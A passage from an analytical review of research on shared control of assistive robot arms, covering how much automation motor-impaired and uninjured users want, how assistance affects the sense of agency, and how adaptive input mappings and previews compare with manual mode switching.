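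Each participant tuned the system first for reaching to grasp an object, then for reaching into a bowl with a spoon. They started the second task from the setting they had chosen for the first. On average, the injured participants then asked for more help (p = 0.020), and the uninjured ones asked for less (p = 0.006) even though they became slower.

People were evidently willing to give up some performance for more control, but not all of the assistance. Although they had tried the highest preset level of help, in 7 of the 34 rounds of tuning they chose a setting that was clearly slower, and in 14 they chose one that required more mode switches. Every chosen setting still lay between the lowest and highest preset levels, so nobody went back to steering alone.

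The difference between the two groups matters because, according to Nanavati and colleagues, only about half of user studies of physically assistive robots include people with the disabilities in question. If uninjured people typically want less help than the intended users, studies that rely on uninjured people will overestimate how much control the intended users want. But four men are too few to establish that. They were also older on average than the uninjured group (35 against 26), and age or experience with computers could have contributed to the difference.

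The paper overstates another comparison. With the presets, the injured participants were significantly slower than the uninjured ones, but with their own settings the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.096), and the paper calls the two groups "statistically equivalent". As with the feeding robot, a difference that is not significant in a small sample may still be real.

In the feeding study, participants with more severe impairments liked the robot more, but the results do not show that they wanted it to decide more. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report that the six participants with the greatest limitations gave significantly higher scores on items "related to autonomy preference". Those items concerned whether people had enough control over the meal, how much effort it took, and whether they would use the robot daily. These six gave higher scores at every level of autonomy, and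 they also found the robot more useful in general.

### Judging robots from a description

Yang and colleagues showed 21 adults under 35, recruited at an American university, a short video of a mobile robot and described four ways of running it: full autonomy, learning from the user's demonstrations, remote control by a hired professional, and remote control by the user. Participants ranked the four options for household tasks that differed in what was at stake.

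For watering plants and fetching the mail, most people preferred the fully autonomous robot or the one they had taught. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies or fetching medication after surgery, they overwhelmingly chose to control the robot themselves and ranked full autonomy last. Preferences for feeding a dog and playing board games with a sick mother fell in between. Many wanted a human in charge of those tasks, though not necessarily themselves.

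Risk is a plausible reason to want control, including when a robot holds a fork near someone's face. But taking control reduces the risk only if the user can steer well. Some of Yang and colleagues' participants ranked the user-controlled robot lower because they doubted their steering. That doubt would be much more serious for someone who steers with a sip-and-puff switch. The study did not recruit people with motor impairments, have anyone use a robot, or offer shared control as a choice. Yang and colleagues call for research with physically disabled people.

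Fischer-Janzen, Wendt and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms*, did survey disabled people, but they asked a different question, which was whether people could use their system. The user looks at an object, such as a bottle, and the robot arm carries out a whole task with it. They showed a video of this to 14 people with severe motor disabilities, 9 relatives and friends, and 11 medical professionals. Half of the 34 said that they, or the person they cared for, could use the system. Three said no and the rest did not answer. Only one of the disabled respondents had ever used a robot arm.

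In a second study, 24 people without disabilities tried the arm, unaware that an experimenter was starting each movement by hand. Nine made only positive comments, three only negative ones and nine both. Two were unsure whether the robot would stop if they looked away. The robot did all the steering, and most people who gave an answer found the system usable. But Fischer-Janzen and colleagues did not offer an alternative that gave users more or less control. They had decided in advance that the user should always be in charge, so their results cannot confirm that users want this.

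### Which kind of control, and for whom?

The studies differ in who took part, whether those people used a robot, and whether it made errors.

| Study | Participants | Experience of the robot | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baumeister and colleagues, home visits | 15 people with severe motor impairments | Video | None shown |
| Kim and colleagues | 10 people with spinal cord injuries | Real arm, one mode per person | None on purpose |
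| Bhattacharjee and colleagues, laboratory | 10 power-wheelchair users | Real arm, several versions per person | Deliberate, in three of seven trials |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues, online | 8 people with motor impairments | Video of an actor | Deliberate, in three of seven trials |
| Gopinath and colleagues | 4 people with spinal cord injuries, 13 uninjured | Real arm, adjustable help | None on purpose |
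| Yang and colleagues | 21 young adults at a university | Video and written scenarios | Imagined risks only |
| Fischer-Janzen and colleagues, survey | 14 people with severe motor disabilities, 20 relatives, friends and professionals | Video | None on purpose |
| Fischer-Janzen and colleagues, laboratory | 24 people without disabilities | Real arm, secretly run by an experimenter | None on purpose |

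Only the laboratory part of the feeding study combined disabled participants, a real robot and planned errors, and it found no significant preference. Testing the claim would require an experiment in which disabled people try both steering an arm by hand and leaving the task to an autonomous one, with realistic mistakes in both conditions, and none of these studies did this.

There is little evidence that people with severe motor impairments want to steer assistive robots themselves. The best evidence is that some of Kim's participants enjoyed being in charge. But manual control takes effort, Gopinath's injured participants asked for more help, and one man wanted to give the feeding robot only a single command. The preference for less help is clearest among uninjured people, who can steer easily with a joystick.

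There is more evidence that people want to decide what the robot does, when and how fast, though much of it comes from individual comments. The man who wanted to give a single command also wanted users to be able to change the speed easily, because "everyone feeds themselves in life at different speeds". Pascher's thesis cites an experiment by Pollak and colleagues in which a manual mode reduced the stress of working with a robot. In this mode, the robot performed its tasks only when the person prompted it, so participants controlled the timing but not the movement.

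Whether people want to intervene depends on whether the robot makes errors. A person may be content to let the robot choose how to pick up a strawberry until it drops one. The participant who wanted the robot to ask for instructions after a failure was describing a system that acts autonomously most of the time but leaves difficult decisions to him. Such a system would suit the people in the home interviews who wanted to drink alone but distrusted autonomous robots, if they could answer its question without calling a caregiver.

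## Does assistance weaken the feeling of being in control?

Users can feel more or less in control of a robot than they actually are. Psychologists call this feeling the sense of agency, which *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* (Moore, 2016) defines as the feeling of control over actions and their consequences. People can have it even when their actions have no effect. For example, most of the buttons at pedestrian crossings in New York do nothing because timers change the lights, but few people who press them notice.

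Roboticists care about the feeling of being in control, or sense of agency, because people may misuse or abandon a device they do not feel they control. If assistance weakens that feeling, raising the robot's share of control, α, could speed up a task but lead people to stop using the robot.

### Predicting what the arm will do

According to the comparator model, one of the two most influential theories of the sense of agency, the brain uses a copy of each command it sends to the muscles to predict what the person will see and feel. It then compares this prediction with what the senses register. The person experiences the event as their own doing if the two match, and the sense of agency weakens if they differ.

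The model starts from the body's own movements, but it also applies to a joystick once the user has learned what each push does. Someone who pushes right expects the robot's hand to move right. With blending, the AI may turn the hand towards a bottle straight ahead, and the larger α is, the further the hand strays from the user's prediction. Assistance should therefore weaken the sense of agency, unless the AI steers in the direction the user is pushing.

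According to the rival theory, people infer their agency from context, such as whether an event followed their intention and had no other plausible cause. Moore and others later combined the two theories into a "cue integration" theory, in which the brain uses both kinds of information and gives more weight to whichever is more reliable at the time. If people cannot predict exactly what a control will do, they may judge how much control they had by how well the task went. Assistance that improves the result could then strengthen their sense of agency.

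### Asking people or timing them

Psychologists also distinguish the feeling of agency from the judgement of agency. The feeling is the background sense of control that accompanies voluntary movement when the person is not thinking about it. The judgement is a conscious conclusion about who caused something. If a person alone in a room presses a switch and something unexpected happens, they may feel that they did not cause it but still conclude that they did, because nobody else was there.

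Questionnaires measure participants' judgement of how much control they had. They are easy to use with a robot, but participants may guess which answers the researchers hope for. Intentional binding is supposed to measure the feeling of control without asking about it. In a typical test, the participant presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later and estimates the time between the two. People tend to perceive an action and its effect as closer together in time when they acted voluntarily, so researchers take a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

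Researchers dispute whether temporal binding measures the sense of agency. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding* cites research suggesting that binding depends on seeing one event as the cause of another, whether or not anyone acted intentionally. *Temporal binding and sense of agency in major depression* found no significant relationship between binding and questionnaire scores. Measuring binding also requires a distinct action followed by a distinct effect, whereas steering is continuous. Most of the evidence on shared control therefore comes from questionnaires and concerns the judgement of agency.

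### Five levels of help

Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, tested the effect of α on 24 people, most of them under 31. Participants used a three-axis joystick to bring a robot arm's gripper to a small can of tomato paste. The system blended their commands with those of an automatic controller that had the can's location and steered straight towards it. The arm moved only while the participant used the joystick, at the speed the participant set, and α affected only its direction. With α at 1, the arm travelled in a straight line to the can whichever way the participant pushed.

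Each participant reached for the can in five pairs of attempts, without knowing α. After each pair, they said which attempt had involved more help or that there was no difference. They were right on average for three of the five pairs, compared with fewer than two expected from guessing. Most did not notice a difference of 0.1 in α, but correct answers outnumbered wrong ones when the difference was 0.2.

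In the second attempt of each pair, α was 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and participants then rated four statements about that attempt on a five-point scale. One was that the arm moved "as if it was obeying my will". The others covered whether participants felt they were controlling the arm, whether they were causing its movement, and whether it had failed to move as they intended. Agency scores fell on all four statements as α rose.

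Scores differed significantly between every pair of α levels except 0 and 0.25, and 0.75 and 1. A designer could perhaps set α to 0.25 without much reducing the user's sense of agency. But each person rated each level only once, so the study could easily have missed a small drop.

Assistance also shortened the gripper's path. Across all 120 rated attempts, longer paths went with higher agency (r = 0.52), which Collier and colleagues interpret as a possible trade-off between agency and performance. But raising α straightens the path by design and also lowers agency scores, so path length and agency would be correlated even if path length did not affect how people felt. Comparing attempts with the same α would show whether people feel more agency when they take longer paths, but the paper does not report this. In some attempts at high α, people took a nearly direct path and still scored above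 the midpoint for agency.

### Letting users set α

In the second part of the experiment, the same participants set α themselves with a dial, and a screen showed the current value. Each made eight attempts, four at a tall, thin bottle and four at a golf ball on a tee, which requires more precise positioning. They could turn the dial before or during an attempt, and the researchers told them that speed did not matter.

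In 53.6% of the 192 attempts, α averaged about 0.5. This may not reflect a preference for equal shares, because the dial started at 0.5 every time, which Collier and colleagues acknowledge may have biased the result. In two thirds of the attempts, α did not change after the attempt began. The researchers suspect that using the dial took too much attention. Some participants may also have chosen a setting beforehand and been content with it. Starting the dial at a random value each time would have helped to show whether participants preferred equal shares or just left the dial where it was.

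The settings far from 0.5 are more informative, because participants had to turn the dial to reach them. α averaged around 1 in 20.3% of attempts and was 0 in only 4.7%. People chose almost full automation about four times as often as steering alone, even though high values of α had given them the weakest sense of agency. But each person made eight attempts, so as few as five people could account for all the settings near 1.

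### An angle as a substitute for a questionnaire

To adjust α to the user's sense of agency, the software would have to estimate that feeling while the arm is moving. Collier and colleagues propose using the disagreement angle, which is the angle between the user's command and the command the arm actually executes:

θ = arctan2(|output × user|, output · user)

The first term is the size of the cross product of the two commands and the second is their dot product. The arctan2 function converts them into an angle between 0 and 180 degrees.

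In the earlier example of blending, the user pushes right, (1, 0), while the AI steers forward, (0, 1). With α at 0.25, the output is (0.75, 0.25). The cross product of the user's input and the output has a size of 0.25 and their dot product is 0.75, so the angle between them is about 18 degrees. The table also covers the other two values of α and gives the speed of the hand as a percentage of full speed.

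| Robot's share α | Output (right, forward) | Disagreement angle | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | (0.75, 0.25) | 18° | 79% |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 45° | 71% |
| 0.75 | (0.25, 0.75) | 72° | 79% |

The comparator model predicts that a larger angle will weaken users' sense of agency if they expect the arm to go where they push. In the experiment, larger average angles occurred mainly in attempts with agency scores below the midpoint. But Collier and colleagues show this only in a plot, without a statistical test, and α again affects both measures.

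The angle also does not measure speed. Suppose the user pushes right and the AI steers left. With α at 0.4, the arm moves right at a fifth of full speed, but the angle is zero, as if the two agreed. With α at 0.6, the arm moves left just as slowly and the angle jumps to 180 degrees. Collier and colleagues avoided the loss of speed by setting the arm's speed from the joystick alone, but ordinary blending does not.

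A small disagreement angle is not evidence that the user is in control, because the angle is zero whenever the two commands point the same way, even if α is 1 and the user has no influence on the direction. The user may well feel in control until they try to turn.

The direction a user pushes does not always match the movement they expect, either. Someone with a tremor, or someone using a switch with only two directions, often cannot push the way they want the arm to go. If the AI corrects the movement, the angle between the push and the arm's movement grows even though the arm is doing what the person intended.

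The result of an action also affects how much control people feel. Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe (2018), in *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency*, had people steer a dot around obstacles to a square that switched unpredictably between white and blue. Arriving while the square was white counted as a success, and while it was blue as a failure. The steering was almost identical in both cases, but people reported more control over the dot after a success, a difference that the disagreement angle could not capture.

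### When help makes people feel more in control

In some experiments, people felt more in control with help than without it. In *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015) asked 17 students to steer a moving dot into a square with two keys. In half of the trials, the computer ignored key presses that would have turned the dot away when it was already heading roughly towards the square. The students did not know this. When the dot took 0.4 or 0.7 seconds to respond to a key, they performed better with the assistance and reported more control. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, the assistance affected neither their performance nor their ratings.

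Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, tested how much help people can receive before they feel less in control. In two experiments with 30 people each, participants used a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a moving bar. Without telling them, the researchers had the computer reduce the cursor's distance from the centre by a fixed percentage. This is the blending formula applied to positions, so a reduction of 33% corresponds to an α of 0.33. Participants felt more in control at 33% than with no help. Their ratings at 66%, 80%, 85% and 90% did not differ significantly from those without help, and were lower only at 95% and 100%.

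In the experiment with the robot arm, by contrast, agency had already fallen at an α of 0.5. One possible reason is that Collier and colleagues had explained the assistance and kept asking participants how much of it they were getting. But knowing about assistance does not always weaken agency. Ueda and colleagues cite an experiment by Inoue and colleagues in which people felt more in control with assistance even after the researchers had told them about it.

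Cue integration is another possible explanation. The delays that Wen and colleagues used made it hard to tell which key press had caused which turn, so participants had reason to judge their control by the result. Users can more easily notice a robot arm departing from their command if it responds promptly and in plain view.

*Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses* (Davis, Abbott and Stuart, 2025) supports this explanation. In the study, 20 people without limb differences wore a shoulder harness that controlled a virtual gripper through a cable, and tried to stop an object from slipping. The software helped by closing the gripper after a delay of up to 0.6 seconds, which participants could feel through the cable. Help within half a second reduced the slip, but participants reported less agency with help than without it at every delay.

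The loss of agency was smallest when help came after 0.4 or 0.5 seconds, close to the participants' median reaction time of 0.38 seconds. Help that comes when the user would have acted anyway seems to preserve the sense of agency better, but it loses most of the benefit. Immediate help shortened the slip by 25 cm on average, and help after half a second by only 2.5 cm.

Endo, Fröhner and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of External Force on Agency in Physical Human-Machine Interaction*, report "stronger agency when being appropriately assisted", but the comparison is with wrong assistance. Their 22 participants moved a handle towards a target while a motor pushed it towards the right target, pushed it towards a wrong one or did nothing. On a scale from 0 to 1, participants rated their agency at 0.76 without assistance, 0.68 with correct assistance and 0.56 with wrong assistance. Only the difference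 between no assistance and wrong assistance was statistically significant. Intentional binding was strongest with correct assistance, but assistance had no significant overall effect on it.

People who steer with a sip-and-puff switch or have to cycle through control modes may be more like the students whose dot responded late than like Collier's participants. If they find it hard to predict what an input will do, help that gets the cup to their mouth could strengthen their sense of agency. None of these experiments tested this.

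The closest study is *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues, 2026), in which steering was extremely difficult. Thirty people without disabilities worked in pairs to control simulated kitchen robots with eye movements, brain signals and jaw clenches. The software classified the brain signals correctly only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With the least automation, only 2 of 15 pairs completed the task. On average, participants felt most in control at the middle level of automation, but no two levels differed significantly. The paper's introduction nevertheless describes the least automated version as significantly worse for the sense of agency.

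### Does feeling in control decide what people choose?

Collier and colleagues cite the experiments by Kim and by Bhattacharjee as signs that people may value control more than efficiency, but neither experiment established this. A small study of a prosthetic hand, *Voluntary Triggering of Shared-Autonomous Prosthetic Control via IMU-Based Motion Gestures* (Zaman, Shi and Jiang, 2025), separates the two questions more clearly. Its 12 participants, one of whom had a limb difference, tried three ways of controlling the hand. In manual mode, the user flapped an elbow to make the hand close or open. In autonomous mode, a neural network decided when to do each, using a wrist camera and touch sensors. In hybrid mode, the hand closed automatically and opened when the user gave the signal.

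| Mode | Feeling of control (1 to 5) | Successful attempts | Votes as preferred mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 4.17 | 95% | 3 |
| Hybrid | 3.25 | 93% | 4.5 |
| Autonomous | 2.25 | 86% | 4.5 |

The half votes come from people who could not decide between two modes. Manual mode came last by only a vote and a half, and 12 people choosing at random would usually produce a gap at least that large, so the study does not show that people prefer automation. Still, manual mode was not the favourite, even though it led by almost two points in the feeling of control.

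Zaman and colleagues suggest that gesturing for every grasp was tiring, and that the novelty of a hand that acts by itself may have inflated the votes for autonomy. The man with the limb difference felt most comfortable with manual mode because it was predictable, but said he would prefer autonomous mode for daily use if it became more reliable. He also informally tried a fourth mode, in which his gesture immediately reversed whatever the hand was doing, and preferred it to the other three.

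In this study's manual mode, users decided when the hand closed but not how each finger moved, and they still rated their control at 4.17 out of 5. Deciding when a robot acts may therefore be enough to make people feel in control. But the autonomous hand also failed in more than a fifth of its attempts to release an object, and those failures alone could have lowered its score.

### Other users and other kinds of help

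Collier and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to disabled or neurodivergent people, who may experience agency differently. Their task was also easier than using an assistive arm in daily life. Participants did not have to rotate the gripper or switch modes, so they could steer fairly well by themselves and had less to gain from help. But the system always knew the right target. An AI that has to infer the goal will sometimes head for the wrong object, and the ratings that Endo and colleagues collected suggest that this would weaken agency further.

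Explaining what the AI is doing might limit the loss of felt control. In *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control and acceptability* (Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian, 2023), people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, and a computer made the choice in some trials. Their sense of agency, measured by intentional binding, was stronger when the computer displayed its confidence in each answer. The task involved a single key press, so the effect may not carry over to steering a robot arm.

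None of these studies examined an AI that changes the input mapping. If the comparator model is right, the sense of agency should weaken after each change and recover once the user can predict what a push will do.

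## Who should decide when the input mapping changes?

Each time an AI changes the input mapping, the user must relearn what a push will do, so it matters who triggers the change and what the user knows beforehand. The software can switch to a new mapping on its own, switch when the user pauses, or wait until the user presses a button. It can also preview the next mapping, either all the time or only when it differs enough from the current one. Researchers have tried all five arrangements, mostly in simulations and with people who have no motor impairments.

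### How the software comes up with a mapping

Goldau and Frese (2021), in *Learning to Map Degrees of Freedom for Assistive User Control*, tested their camera-based network on a simulated robot that drives on a flat surface. The robot has four degrees of freedom (DoFs): forward and back, sideways, rotation, and opening and closing its gripper. Two or three people produced the training data by steering the robot to fetch boxes, using a gamepad that controlled all four DoFs at once. The network learned from these recordings which movements people tend to make given how the scene looks.

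The network's output is a covariance matrix, a table of how much people use each movement in such a scene and which movements they use together. The software then looks for the mapping D that brings a simple input device as close as possible to what the user probably wants:

choose D to minimise the average of ‖V − DD⁺V‖²

V is the movement the user wants, and DD⁺V is the closest movement they can produce with the mapping D. The solution comes from principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most. The first column of D is the direction that covers most of the expected movement. The next column is at right angles to the first and covers most of what remains.

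Suppose, with invented numbers, that only driving forward and turning right matter, and that people usually do both together in scenes like the current one. The matrix might contain 0.5 for each movement alone and 0.3 for the two together. The first column then mixes them equally and covers 80% of the expected movement. The second mixes driving forward with turning left and covers the other 20%. Someone with a single joystick axis would start with the first mixture and need to switch to the second only for the remaining movement.

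The network predicts a line of movement but not the direction along it, which the user chooses by pushing the joystick forward or back.

For *In Time and Space*, Pascher and colleagues used their script instead of a network so that a network's mistakes would not distort the comparison of interfaces. The script is given the target's location and ranks its five mappings by assumed usefulness: the combined movement first, then the sideways correction, travel alone, rotation alone and the fingers. The sideways correction runs at right angles to the first suggestion, so the user can adjust the gripper's position without disturbing its orientation. The script recalculates all five mappings while the arm moves. In the best case, the user needs only the first suggestion and its updates.

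In *Probabilistic Combination of Heuristic Behaviors for Shared Assistive Robot Control*, Goldau and Frese (2024) used a camera again but replaced the trained network with seven simple behaviours, such as approaching an object, looking around and keeping the gripper upright. Each behaviour generates possible movements. The software weights these by how well the behaviour fits the situation, adds them up and extracts the dominant direction, again with principal component analysis. A ready-made image network and a depth camera find objects the gripper could grasp.

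When two objects lie ahead, this software first suggests a path between them, which brings the gripper closer to both. Once the user turns slightly towards one, the software gives that object more weight and next suggests a path straight to it. If the user never turns, the gripper passes between the two. The user thus picks the object by steering, and the software does not have to guess early.

### Switching without asking

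Herlant and colleagues compared three rules on their simulated robot, which had one mode for horizontal movement and one for vertical. Under the manual rule, only the user could switch modes. Under the automatic rule, the software switched modes when that would save time, but the user could switch back at any time. Under the forced rule, the software returned to the faster mode after every step, so a user who preferred the other mode could move only one step at a time in it.

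Users felt comfortable with automatic switching and reported that it happened when and where they would have switched themselves. But the software was given the goal and had only two modes to choose from, so errors were unlikely. The same two keys also controlled both modes, so if the mode changed halfway along a path, pressing the same key again moved the robot at right angles to its previous direction. This is harmless on a screen, but a robot arm holding a full cup could spill it.

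To avoid such surprises, Goldau and Frese never changed the mapping while the user was pressing a key. In their 2021 experiment, the network updated it as soon as the user let go. If the user then did nothing for five seconds, a timer brought up the remaining movements.

Pascher and colleagues give a different account in their overview of this research. They write that having to wait five seconds for a new mapping frustrated users, so the group looked for other triggers. But the timer also ran under manual control, which is where users complained about the wait. Under adaptive control, some complained that the mapping changed too quickly. Sometimes two movements also swapped keys, so users could not learn which key did what.

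In the experiment, 23 participants each fetched two boxes in twelve rounds, using adaptive mappings in six of the rounds. They were 21 seconds faster on average with adaptive mappings, but the statistical test treats each person's six pairs of rounds as independent, which makes the saving look more certain than it is. Participants rated manual control 1.7 points easier on a scale from 0 to 4. After about ten more minutes of practice, four of them found adaptive control faster and easier than before, but still not quite as easy as manual control.

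A pause is also ambiguous. People stop steering to look at the gripper, to think or to rest, and may then want to continue the same movement. Someone who tires quickly, or who steers with their breath, would probably trigger many unintended mapping changes.

*LAMS* (Tao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a 1.5-second pause with a real arm and an AI that made real mistakes. After each pause, the software sends a written description of the scene to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024. The model assigns one robot movement to each of the joystick's four directions, and a screen shows the assignments. Users can correct any direction with a separate button, and the system turns their corrections into rules for later assignments.

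Ten people aged 21 to 25 each poured water and put a book on a shelf three times, with the objects in different places. Between the first and third rounds, the average number of corrections fell from 7.5 to 3.9 for the water and from 6.3 to 3.3 for the book. In the third round, people switched by hand 71% less often for the water and 64% less often for the book than they did with fixed groups of movements. More people chose this system than any of the three alternatives as the easiest, the least mentally demanding and the most satisfying.

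The participants preferred it despite frequent errors. The mapping was right 80% of the time when a user needed to tilt the gripper up or down, but only 50% of the time for rolling it and 40% for turning it sideways. A newer language model would probably do better. This result counts against the idea that users must approve every change, at least when mistakes are harmless and easy to correct. In this system, switching to a wrong mapping did not move the robot, and users could see the mapping on the screen and correct it with one or two presses. The participants also held a game controller with a correction button for each direction. With a single switch, every mistake would take far more effort to correct.

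### Changing only on request

In *Adapt or Perish?* (Kronhardt, Rübner and colleagues, 2022), the user decides when the mapping changes. The software works out new mappings whenever the arm stops, but the old mapping stays active until the user presses a button. A user who stops to look can therefore continue the same movement afterwards.

Because of the pandemic, the 39 participants took part at home with their own virtual-reality headsets. They used a two-axis joystick to steer a virtual arm and move a block onto a target, eight times with each of three methods. One method was manual mode switching. The other two used scripted adaptive mappings and differed only in whether one arrow or two showed where each joystick axis would move the gripper.

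Adaptive mapping reduced mode switches from about 18 per task to 13 or 14, although a software error left only 20 people's data for this comparison. It did not significantly change task times, workload or the participants' ranking of the methods. Part of the problem was that participants could decide when the mapping changed by pressing a button, but had to press it to find out what the new mapping would be. One participant complained, "I did not know which combination would be next when I pressed A."

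Lack of practice probably mattered too. People had one practice run per method, and they were slower with whichever adaptive method they tried first. Those who began with the single arrow took 55 seconds per task with it and later 34 seconds with the double arrow, while those who began with the double arrow took 58 seconds with it and later 38 with the single arrow. Manual control took roughly the same time whatever the order. With longer practice, adaptive mapping might have been faster than manual control.

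### Showing the next mapping in advance

Feedforward means showing people what a control will do before they use it. *In Time and Space*, by Pascher and colleagues, describes a virtual arm with two arrows attached to its gripper. The light blue arrow showed the movement the joystick currently produced, and the dark blue one showed the movement the script rated best. Pressing a button switched the joystick to the suggested mapping, and further presses went through the other four.

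In one version, the dark blue arrow was always visible and updated as the arm moved. In the other, it appeared only when the suggestion differed from the current movement by at least 20%, and a beep and a short vibration announced it. A difference of 0% means the two movements point the same way, and 100% means they are opposite. If the percentage is proportional to the change in the cosine of the angle between them, 20% corresponds to about 53 degrees, so a user could steer well away from the suggested path without getting an alert.

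The researchers expected that a constantly changing arrow would require attention but let people switch as early as they liked, while alerts would interrupt people but let them relax in between. They tested this on 24 people aged 19 to 37, none of whom reported a relevant motor impairment. Each person moved a block to a target 24 times with each version and 24 times with manual mode switching. The table compares the results with those of the 2022 experiment, which used a very similar task. The workload scores come from a standard questionnaire and have a maximum of 100.

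| Experiment | Method | Time per task | Mode switches | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kronhardt and colleagues | Manual | 47.4 s | 17.9 | 40.4 |
| | Adaptive, two arrows | 42.6 s | 12.9 | 43.3 |
| | Adaptive, one arrow | 44.0 s | 14.2 | 40.5 |
| Pascher and colleagues | Manual | 31.0 s | 19.6 | 34.2 |
| | Adaptive, constant preview | 16.6 s | 9.9 | 23.2 |
| | Adaptive, alert | 16.5 s | 9.3 | 22.7 |

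Both new versions roughly halved the time and the number of switches compared with manual control, and reduced workload by about a third. All these differences were significant after the researchers removed three people with extreme times and two with extreme numbers of switches. The two versions were almost equal on every measure, so the expected trade-off between constant previews and alerts did not appear.

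Participants also ranked the methods from 1 (best) to 3. The constant preview averaged 1.67, the alert 2.04 and manual control 2.29, but these differences were not significant (p = 0.10). Some participants evidently ranked manual control above at least one of the other methods, even though it was the slowest and most laborious. In the interviews, participants said they missed having control when a suggestion did not match what they expected.

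### What people do when the alert sounds

With both new versions, the mapping changed only when the user pressed the button, so users formally had the final say. The interviews show that they used it very differently. With alerts, many switched as soon as they heard the beep. One said they "did not have to think a lot", and another could do the task "entirely brainlessly". One participant tried it with closed eyes, which "worked surprisingly well".

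It worked because the script always knew the right target. Someone who accepts every suggestion without looking at it controls the mapping only in the sense that nothing happens until they press the button. This habit can make asking first as unsafe as silent consent. One participant relied on the alerts so much that when something went wrong, they could not think what to do and forgot they had other options.

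With a real AI, this habit would lead to errors. If one suggestion in ten were wrong, independently of the others, a user who accepted nine suggestions per task would accept at least one wrong suggestion in 61% of tasks. The experiment cannot show how many of these errors people would catch, or whether they would become more careful after the first few.

With the constant preview, people examined the suggestions more closely because they got no alert to switch. Some waited for an arrow that was straight and easy to understand. They also hesitated more often about how to approach the block. Several felt too directed by the alerts, and one valued the "freedom to experiment" that the constant preview gave. Another called the constant preview "the golden middle" between the comfort of alerts and the control of manual switching.

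The alert also annoyed people, and one called it "weird and horrible". Another suggested several thresholds with increasingly strong signals, instead of a single loud signal that felt like an order. The researchers recommend letting users adjust the threshold and the signal.

A constant preview therefore looks like the better starting point for an AI that makes mistakes. It was as fast as the alert in this experiment and gave people a reason to look before they pressed. But that conclusion rests on interviews with young people without impairments. Someone who finds it hard to keep watching the gripper, or whose headrest limits their view of it, may need a signal.

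### What made the new methods faster?

Pascher and colleagues write that their results "conclusively establish" the advantage of adaptive mapping combined with feedforward. The experiment establishes that their two versions beat manual switching on this task, using a script that always had the correct target, but not that feedforward made the difference.

Unlike the 2022 methods, the new ones previewed the next mapping and used one joystick axis instead of two. The researchers switched to one axis to reduce mental effort, since users would have to think about only one movement at a time. Either change could have produced the improvement. To separate their effects, an experiment would also need to test one axis without a preview and two axes with a preview.

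The manual control times suggest that other things changed between the experiments as well. Manual control used the same four modes in both and took about as many switches, yet the time people needed to complete the task fell from 47 seconds in the earlier experiment to 31 in the later one. People in the later experiment had eight practice runs instead of one and three times as many measured runs, and an experimenter was present to explain the system. Times with adaptive mapping fell far more, from about 43 seconds to 16.5, but some of this improvement may also come from the longer training, since people in the 2022 experiment became much faster at adaptive control with practice.

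Fewer switches could plausibly account for most of the time saved. On a real arm, Herlant and colleagues found that each change of mode took one to three seconds on average, depending on the modes involved. People in the *In Time and Space* experiment saved about 14 seconds and 10 switches per task, or 1.4 seconds per switch. In the 2022 experiment, the two-arrow method saved about 5 seconds and 5 switches, or roughly 1 second per switch. By this rough comparison, the two experiments agree quite well. The 5-second saving in 2022 was too small to detect among people whose average times varied by about 20 seconds, so the group's overview is wrong to count it as significant.

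Switch counts can also understate the burden of manual control because people sometimes take longer routes to avoid switching. In an online test by Herlant and colleagues, a simulated robot could reach its goal through a diagonal tunnel, which required more mode switches, or by a longer route around the obstacles. When switching was instant, nearly everyone took the tunnel, but with a delay of one second per switch, some people chose the longer route. Only five people did this task, but the result suggests that researchers should measure the path and the time as well as the number of switches.

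### Leaving virtual reality

Adaptive mapping showed a smaller advantage with a real arm and camera. In their 2024 experiment, Goldau and Frese asked 18 people without motor impairments to move two objects from a shelf to a basket. Participants steered by tilting their heads and wore smart glasses that showed the current movement in the centre and the new suggestion at the side. They nodded or flicked their heads to choose between movements. Each person used both the adaptive system and a version with only the standard movements.

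Adaptive mapping again reduced mode switches, but people were slower with it for the first object and only slightly faster for the second. The workload questionnaire showed no clear difference. Some people found the changing arrows mentally tiring, while others found moving diagonally less work than planning a series of straight movements. Standard control had the advantage that users could memorize the modes.

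Still, 14 of the 18 participants preferred the adaptive system. They could always return to the standard movements by nodding, so they never had to accept a bad suggestion. One participant said the suggested directions often did not fit what he wanted. The result does not show how much people would have liked the suggestions without the option to refuse all of them.

The first test with the intended users took place at REHACARE, a trade fair for rehabilitation and care in Düsseldorf. For *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application*, Goldau, Pascher and colleagues recruited 24 wheelchair users aged 19 to 68, with conditions that included muscular atrophy, multiple sclerosis and stroke. Twenty had limited use of their arms and hands, three had none, and one had full use. Ten had at least tried an assistive robot arm before.

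Sixteen people steered with head movements and eight with a joystick, depending on their abilities, and all saw the suggestions on smart glasses. Sixteen of the 24 then also tried large buttons that they could press with any part of the body. The task was again to fetch boxes from a shelf, and participants could take them in any order. The software had to work out which box the user wanted, but the researchers had entered the positions of all the boxes in advance because they expected the camera to make errors at a crowded fair.

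After a practice run with individual help, every participant completed the task. The researchers analysed 69 of the 81 measured runs, excluding those with outside interruptions or major complications. The paper reports "consistently high success rates" but no percentage. Completion times and the number of switches did not differ significantly between the input devices, but this is weak evidence that the devices work equally well, because the groups were small and people's abilities varied widely. Most participants who tried the buttons preferred them to the device they started with.

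Goldau and colleagues conclude that physical effort and time pressure were low, and that the system therefore improves on earlier ones. The low ratings are encouraging for people who tire easily. But no participant used manual mode switching, so the experiment cannot show an improvement over it. In the interviews, only a few participants said they found the control intuitive at first, and some said they felt mentally overstrained.

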